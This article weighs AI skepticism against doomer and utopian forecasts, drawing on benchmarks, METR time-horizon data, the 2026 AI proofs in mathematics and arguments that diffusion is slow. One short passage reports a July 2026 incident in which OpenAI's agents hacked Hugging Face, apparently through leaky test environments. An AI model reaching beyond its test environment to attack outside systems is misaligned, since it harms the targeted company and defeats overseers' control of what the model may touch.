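# AI skepticism: the case that AI will change society less than advertised, compared with doomer and utopian forecasts

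## Who are the AI skeptics, and what do the three camps predict?

AI skepticism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is weaker, slower to spread or less profitable than its makers say, and that it will not remake society within a few years. Skeptics disagree with two other groups. Doomers, as they are commonly called, though many of them dislike the label, think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. Utopians expect advanced AI to bring abundance, cures and very fast progress soon. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 turned an old dispute among researchers into a public one with a great deal of money at stake.

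### Basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by having it predict each next fragment and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. They then train it further, with examples of good answers and rewards for correct results, until it can answer questions, work through problems and take actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. Typically, a language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

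A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It measures capability, which is what a system can do under test, but not impact, which is the change AI causes in output, jobs, science or daily life. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the difference with the bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers, but this is little evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards recall and much of a lawyer's work has no single right answer to grade against.

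Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Neither has an agreed test, and industry leaders disagree about how close AGI is. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, putting himself "70 to 80%" of the way there, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang held that AGI had already arrived. Huang's standard was an agent that creates a billion-dollar app that goes viral and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

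In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the definition of AGI has been weakened from flexible competence in unfamiliar settings to high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. The same AI systems can therefore fulfill a forecast of "AGI by 2030" under one definition but not another.

### Four claims inside "AI is overhyped"

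People who call AI overhyped may mean any of four things, and each can be true while the others are false.

One skeptical argument is that language models have a low ceiling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, told the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily (아시아경제) in January 2026 that the models are sophisticated imitators, weak wherever their training data is sparse. He thinks AGI is possible, but only if researchers combine neural networks with older, symbol-based methods and add ideas that nobody has had yet. The linguist Emily Bender goes further. Her "stochastic parrots" paper, written with three colleagues, argues that language models understand language no more than parrots do, according to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna built on that argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

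Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a narrower claim, objecting only to language models. *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying that they are becoming really good at writing code but that this does not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta and raised about a billion dollars to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves by watching it, as a child does.

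Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households, including the changes they make to use it. They expect AI's large effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, whatever the software can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who holds a third position, expects AI to add only a little to economic output over ten years.

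The last claim is that the business is unprofitable. The writer Ed Zitron, whose case Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI summarised in October 2025, thinks OpenAI will never make a profit because its models cost too much to run for the value they create. He also thinks its collapse could spread through the technology industry. Marcus agrees about the profits, and in November 2026, after sharp falls in AI-related shares, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that investors seemed at last to have noticed.

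A low ceiling on AI capabilities would make the other three claims more likely, but none of them depends on it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gained many new readers, and they told those readers that they had misunderstood it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

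The business claim is likewise separate from the ceiling claim. Marcus argues, in part, that every developer uses similar techniques on similar data, so no one keeps a lead and price wars erode profits. If that is right, investors lose money while customers get strong AI at low prices. That would be bad for OpenAI, but it wouldn't show that the technology is useless. Conversely, a few AI companies could grow very rich without much effect on national growth in an economy of some thirty trillion dollars a year.

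People therefore often use evidence for one claim to support another. A stock market crash is weak evidence about what a model can do, and a proved theorem is little help in predicting next year's productivity figures.

### Two questions that divide the camps

Doomers and utopians both expect AI to be far more powerful than skeptics do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about superintelligence, summarized their forecast in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the hopeful end, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He wrote that AI powerful enough to do this could arrive as early as 2026. Axios excerpts the essay in *Shield your eyes*, alongside similar manifestos.

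These positions differ on how powerful AI will become and whether the result will be good. Yudkowsky and Amodei nearly agree about how powerful it will become, but they make opposite forecasts about the result. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes both outcomes. It tells a single story of AI systems that improve their successors, then splits near the end into two versions, one ending in human extinction and the other in abundance. Bender and Hanna also see boosters and doomers as similar, but more critically. KQED's summary of an interview with them calls the two groups "flip sides of the same coin".

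The camps also overlap. Amodei wrote in the same essay that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be, so he expects AI to be powerful and is undecided, or at least worried, about the outcome. LeCun is even harder to place. He thinks today's models are a dead end, but he expects a different approach to produce better machines, and he isn't afraid of them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun dismissed even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what they were told to do, and he blamed "leaky" test environments.

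*Five Worlds of AI*, published in April 2023 by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, had already made finer distinctions than the three camps. It describes five extreme futures and is modelled on a famous 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that named five possible worlds for complexity theory. Aaronson and Barak first ask whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation recognisably continues, and then whether things go well.

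| World | How powerful AI becomes | Result | Nearest camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Runs out of steam, or costs too much to use widely | Limited, for good and bad | Skeptics such as Zitron |
| Futurama | On a par with the industrial revolution; remains a tool | Mostly good | Narayanan and Kapoor, roughly |
| AI-Dystopia | As in Futurama | Mostly bad: surveillance, lost jobs, a tiny rich elite | Critics of corporate power |
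| Singularia | Like an alien civilisation far beyond humans | Good | Utopians |
| Paperclipalypse | As in Singularia | Human extinction | Doomers |

Aaronson and Barak warn that the future may mix their worlds or move from one to another, depending partly on laws and politics. Impagliazzo's worlds, by contrast, correspond to sets of mathematical conjectures, one of which has always been true. Aaronson and Barak model AI-Fizzle on nuclear power, which thrilled people at first but decades later had not fulfilled most of its promise, arguably more for political than technical reasons. The worlds also call for different policies. Regulation matters little if AI fizzles. In Futurama, it should mostly prevent concentrations of power that would lead to AI-Dystopia. Ordinary rules could delay Paperclipalypse by only a few years.

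A commenter, "matt", thought the scheme explained why people worried about AI talk past each other. Some are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, others between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and each group assumes that its own pair are the real options. Yudkowsky also commented, objecting to the paperclip image, which usually involves an AI with one strange, overriding goal. He argued that an AI with thousands of assorted desires would also bring doom if human happiness was not among the things that satisfied them best.

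In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters collectively gave Futurama a 29.9% chance, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves about a quarter for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. The numbers are best read as a sign of how little agreement there is, because the question resolves in 2050 and the forecasters were self-selected.

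The scheme has no world for AI that is mediocre, widespread and harmful, which is roughly what Marcus, Bender and many other skeptics fear. AI-Dystopia assumes AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, and AI-Fizzle assumes limited harm.

### Quarrels over the labels

That gap caused a dispute in December 2024. After a conference on AI risk, the technology journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his newsletter, Platformer. He argued that AI's critics fall into two groups: outsiders, who believe AI "is fake and sucks", and insiders, who work on AI and believe it is "real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second group. As evidence that AI is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a collection of surprising uses, including a system that detected tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He named Marcus as the source of the "fake and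 sucks" view but admitted that Marcus does not quite say it.

Marcus replied within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the choice a false one, because an AI that is blind to facts is well suited to propaganda, and one that produces false information can still end up being used to choose targets for weapons. A person can doubt that bigger language models will become AGI, doubt the business model, and still think the tools are already dangerous. Marcus also wants far more regulation than the word "skeptic" might suggest. He would bet heavily that returns on language models were diminishing but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He called for work on a global treaty to begin immediately, arguing that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was enough to justify it.

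Newton's two labels combine separate questions, whether AI is powerful ("real") and whether its results are harmful ("dangerous"). A critic can answer them in any combination. Newton made a stronger point when he asked skeptics to plan for a world in which the models keep improving, and Marcus agreed with him on that.

In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley (2024), a self-described skeptic, tried to replace the two groups with nine. They include cognitive scientists, defenders of human art and literature, teachers, scholars of technology and oppression around the DAIR institute, and a "Princeton school" that is fairly relaxed about AI and impatient with doom. Marcus has a category to himself. For each of the other eight, Riley asked whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the eighth, a "neo-Luddite wing"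 that includes Zitron. Riley stresses that the list is his own impression, but at least one person on it accepts his place. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that "technical AI skeptic" sounded right to him. *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton in Disconnect, treats the insult "Luddite" as a badge of honour.

Many people in Riley's groups consider the far future irrelevant. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Bender and Hanna asked readers to focus on AI's real harms "over the End-of-Humanity Hype", according to the title on Bender's University of Washington publication list. They have since recommended "strategic refusal" to ordinary users, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025). In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) likewise lists deepfake pornography, phishing,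 disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking as harms, but concedes that the damage to employment has so far been milder than some people expected.

*AI skepticism*, a topic page on the EA Forum, uses the term differently, to mean doubt about arguments that advanced AI threatens catastrophe. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. By that definition, someone who expects godlike and entirely friendly machines would be a skeptic, though they would more usually be called a utopian.

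Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "skeptic". They write that only people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" could call their view skeptical, since they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change work profoundly. That fairly describes their tone, but they expect AI to change society much less, and much later, than Amodei or Soares do, which is why both sides keep treating them as the leading skeptics.

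The label "normal" has also drawn objections. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use it to mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool and should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They do not mean that AI is mundane or predictable, and they have said that in an ideal world the title would have been simply "AI as Technology". The blogger oliviahelens, who takes superintelligence seriously, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks they have missed the larger matter of how AI may change what it means to be human. A friendlier review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell predicts that misreadings of the phrase will do good, and adds that the argument does not count against laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

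The sharpest attack on the idea of AI as "normal technology" came from Audrey Watters, an education technology writer and fellow critic of the industry. In a talk in November 2026, a month of computer failures and stock market shocks, she found it strange to call anything about AI normal. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejects the doomers' view, arguing that they exaggerate what AI can do and forget that society can respond. But she thinks the word "normal" implies that progress is inevitable, and she draws on the historian David Noble to argue that owners and governments steer technical work towards their own interests.

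This is a partly unfair reading of Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject the idea that technology sets its own course, and they say that AI's harms, including inequality, will probably resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism. Watters does disagree with them about whether to adopt AI, since they want institutions to adapt to it and she wants people to remember that they can refuse it.

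## Is there a limit to what language models can do?

Skeptics have given four main technical reasons to expect language models to stall well short of human ability. They argue that the models recombine text without grasping its meaning, that they fail on problems unlike their training data, that small errors pile up over long tasks, and that either the data or the gains from building bigger models will run out. All four arguments were made before 2026, when AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so those results are a fair test of them.

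### Text without meaning

Bender wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper in 2021 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" describes a random process that follows fixed probabilities, in this case the probabilities that one fragment of text will follow another. They argue that the model has never dealt with the things its words refer to and isn't trying to communicate, so readers supply any meaning they find in its output.

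Part of the argument is philosophical. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world can accept any test score without changing their mind. The other part is a claim about ability, that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written. If so, it should paraphrase fluently but never correctly answer a question that nobody has answered before.

Models no longer learn only by imitating people, however. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely, so the model learns from text that no person wrote. Rearranging existing ideas can also achieve more than the word "parrot" suggests. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician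 Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (2026) that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. He had not expected to see the result in his lifetime.

### Problems unlike the training data

Since before language models existed, Marcus has argued that neural networks in general are weak where their training data is sparse, because they don't reliably learn abstract rules. For example, a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from short examples may fail on long ones.

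The best-known experiment supporting this view came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models might have seen the answers during training. They had some reason to, since people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower.

They therefore used four puzzles whose size they could change without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

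The main comparison was between "reasoning" models, which write out their steps at length before they answer, and ordinary versions of the same models. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. Near that point the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for much more. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt gave them the solution procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that it did worse on River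 Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web, which is the weakness that Marcus describes.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) criticized the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. He also cited outputs in which a model described the pattern and then stopped, to keep the answer short. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

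The impossible puzzles were a plain mistake, and Apple's scores at those sizes are worthless. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The output limit also doesn't explain much of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen accepts this in a revised version and argues instead that the models misjudge how much space they have for output. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model's ability to do it is weak evidence of reasoning.

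So the models of early 2025 really were bad at carrying out long procedures by hand. Shojaee and colleagues also suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers", but later results count against this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing any working. The tasks were different from Apple's, and the model came close to the maximum score, with large gains on all the puzzles and on problems that require many dependent steps.

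### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument concerns length. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every step has a probability *e* of going wrong and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

success = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With a 1% error rate per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%, but at that rate a task of 1,000 steps still succeeds only 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps almost never succeeds.

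The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody fixes errors. If a model catches and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). A model that errs on 1% of steps and fixes nine errors in ten has an effective rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. An agent that writes software can do this fairly easily, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again. The formula also doesn't rule out success at any length. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its effective error rate, so halving the rate doubles that number.

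METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has measured how the length of tasks AI agents can complete has changed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. This is a measure of task difficulty, not of the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

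The table's values up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), and the latest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon, in human working time |
|---|---|
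| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured May 2026) | roughly 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (reported November 2026) | about a work week |

The recent estimates are rough. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had few very long tasks, that many of the human times for those tasks were guesses, and that the model had solved nearly everything. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months,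 but that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

Critics also object to the measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the rise up to 2024 look less impressive, but not the growth since then, because difficulty increases steadily with length above half an hour.

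Even allowing generously for these problems, models have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take many hours, which would not have been possible with a fixed error rate. The formula also fits the pattern of failures poorly. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Random errors would have produced mixed results on most of them. It seems more likely that GPT-5 lacked something that particular tasks required.

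### Running out of data and scale

Early language models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more text. The supply of human writing is limited, and each further improvement requires more computing power than the last. A skeptic could reasonably expect progress to slow as text and computing power became scarce.

Developers found other ways to improve the models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came from reinforcement learning, largely without bigger training runs. In reinforcement learning, models can train on problems with checkable answers even if no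 one has written out the solutions.

Some researchers doubt that this kind of training adds new ability. If an ordinary model gets many attempts at a question, it may eventually find the answer that a reasoning model finds quickly, in which case reinforcement learning has only made the search more efficient. Shojaee and colleagues saw this on an older mathematics test, where the two kinds of model did about equally well when they generated the same total amount of text. But the reasoning models did better on the newer AIME contests and the medium-sized puzzles. An answer that a model would find once in a billion attempts is also useless, so efficient search and new ability are hard to separate in practice.

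Data is still scarce, but how scarce now depends on the field. Coding and mathematics provide almost unlimited practice problems that can be marked reliably. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a research direction.

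### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Erdős unit-distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős had conjectured about 80 years earlier that a known arrangement was essentially the best possible, but the model found a better one.

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

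Then, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi (2026), reports that a single model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, mostly from one standard prompt, and used an average of three hours' computing per solution. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had machine-checked proofs. Besides quasi-Riemann, the model proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to some very hard problems. It also lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices.

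A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work by Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge steered the search at first, but he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end. They produced 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, and specialists confirmed the result the next day. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions.

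These results refute the first two ceiling claims as arguments about what models can do. Nobody knew the answers, so no training text contained them. Skeptics can still question how the models reached the answers and how much the results matter outside mathematics.

### Search and patience

Marcus responded the day after the Erdős announcement in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He called the result impressive but complained that OpenAI had reported its success without disclosing how many prompts had failed. He also quoted the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who had read the model's full output. Most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right, but the model kept pursuing approaches that people had dismissed. Bloom credited its "superhuman levels of patience" and its wide knowledge of existing techniques.

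Marcus's post includes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compared the model to design software that lets architects attempt more daring buildings but isn't a better architect than they are. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the writer Erik Hoel discussed a mathematician who had got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the Erdős result with only a few hints, mainly that the conjecture was already known to be false. Hoel concluded that the new model might be only slightly better than the old one and that OpenAI might just have searched harder. He asked why, in that case, many more problems weren't being solved.

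They were solved in October, and that release also gave the number of problems the model had attempted. If each of the 372 groups counts as one success, the model solved roughly one in eleven. It is far from able to solve any problem on request, but the rate is much too high for luck, and three hours of computing per solution is too little for an exhaustive search. Newport's comparison fits the Riemann proof fairly well, at least in its early weeks, but it fits the October results badly because nobody was guiding the model for most of them.

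Whether AI can invent new mathematical theory is still an open question. Many mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts, and James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say whether the proof contains any or relies on known techniques. Keating's first impression was that its ingredients were "completely different" from those of the quasi-Riemann proof. But patience and a huge memory are also abilities, and a mathematician who solved an 80-year-old problem by trying what everyone else had dismissed would get full credit.

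### Proofs that nobody understands

Another objection is that these proofs explain very little. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to follow, share and learn from a proof. Traditionally, a mathematician who doubted a theorem could work through the argument without trusting anyone else. Mathematicians can't do that with seventeen million lines of code, and Alpöge himself does not yet understand every part.

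The gap has caused practical trouble. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the machine-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper OpenAI published with it, so mathematicians who tried to learn from the paper were studying a different argument from the one the computer had checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the machine-checked version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

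Some of this is already improving. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days, Anthropic researchers used Claude to produce two versions of the Riemann proof, a compact one with 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has worked with three AI systems to write a 265-page account of the proof's ideas, though it still has gaps.

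De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want understanding as well as answers, and so far models have given them far more answers than understanding. But this objection concerns what the proofs are worth to people, not whether a model can find them. In some fields, a correct answer that nobody can explain is still very useful. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works.

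### Work without an answer key

The skeptics' best reply is that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI, because very little other work can be checked so reliably. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks each step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

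The formula for compounding errors gives an idea of how much such a checker helps. If one line in a million contained an uncaught error, a file of 17 million lines would be flawless about once in 24 million attempts. When a checker flags every invalid step, an error delays the work but doesn't ruin the result. There is no equivalent checker for a lawyer's brief or a marketing plan, so a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

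METR's November update tested this by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's own researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend gives skeptics less support. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The test includes few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

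Data from inside AI companies show agents doing worse than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures 33 to 41 times as high. The gap is partly because METR's human testers lack background knowledge and so take longer than experts doing their own jobs, but Naam estimates that this accounts for a factor of ten at most.

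These figures are also evidence against the idea that agents fail at long tasks because errors compound. If that were the reason, an agent that succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks would succeed at about 8% of three-hour tasks. The actual success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 46%. OpenAI's agents evidently fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, so the kind of task must matter a great deal.

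It's harder to say which kinds of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. These categories surely differ in difficulty, but the success rates don't closely match how easy the work is to check. The agents did better at communication than at some kinds of coding, even though a computer can test code and can't mark a memo.

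A METR experiment in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so timing the training shows whether an idea works. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve an already highly tuned record. The best two cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while two older ones made no real progress. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors pay about $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models may do better, but automatic checking was not enough here. Hoel's suggestion that a field must also be *searchable* helps explain why. A model can try thousands of mathematical ideas cheaply, but testing each speedrun idea requires an expensive experiment.

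Other weaknesses have outlasted several generations of models. In *AI #196*, the late November issue that covered the Riemann proof, thezvi called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in several practical ways. These are one heavy user's opinions, though he is hardly a skeptic.

The claims of a general ceiling are therefore wrong. Language models can solve problems whose answers nobody had written down, their errors do not confine them to short tasks, and a limited supply of human text has not stopped their progress. The narrower claim that their skill is very uneven still holds, and a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Understanding AI raised the possibility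 that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. We therefore can't infer much about a model's ability to manage a project from the Riemann proof, or about its mathematics from a badly managed project. Today's weak spots may not be permanent either, as the change in METR's ratings for evaluation design suggests.

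## Why might capable AI change society slowly?

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if its remaining weak spots disappeared. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that most of the delay comes after a model becomes able to do a task. Companies must still build products around the model, people must learn to use them, and institutions must change their rules and routines.

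### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into four stages, adapted from older research on how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one of those products. Diffusion is the wider spread that follows, including the reorganising it requires. Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage, a measure of it and some limits on its speed.

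| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable results; the work of fitting a general tool to a particular job |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
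| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

They argue that AI researchers slow invention by herding around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that herding has not held models back much. But this limit matters least to their case, which depends most on the delays that come after invention.

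AI products take longer to develop than AI methods because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades. Because a crash can kill someone, developers could expand testing only a little in each round.

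Even where safety isn't at stake, AI may change organisations slowly because much of their knowledge is unwritten. A model can't look up how a particular insurer handles awkward claims if nobody has written it down. What the model learns at one insurer may be confidential, or useless at another.

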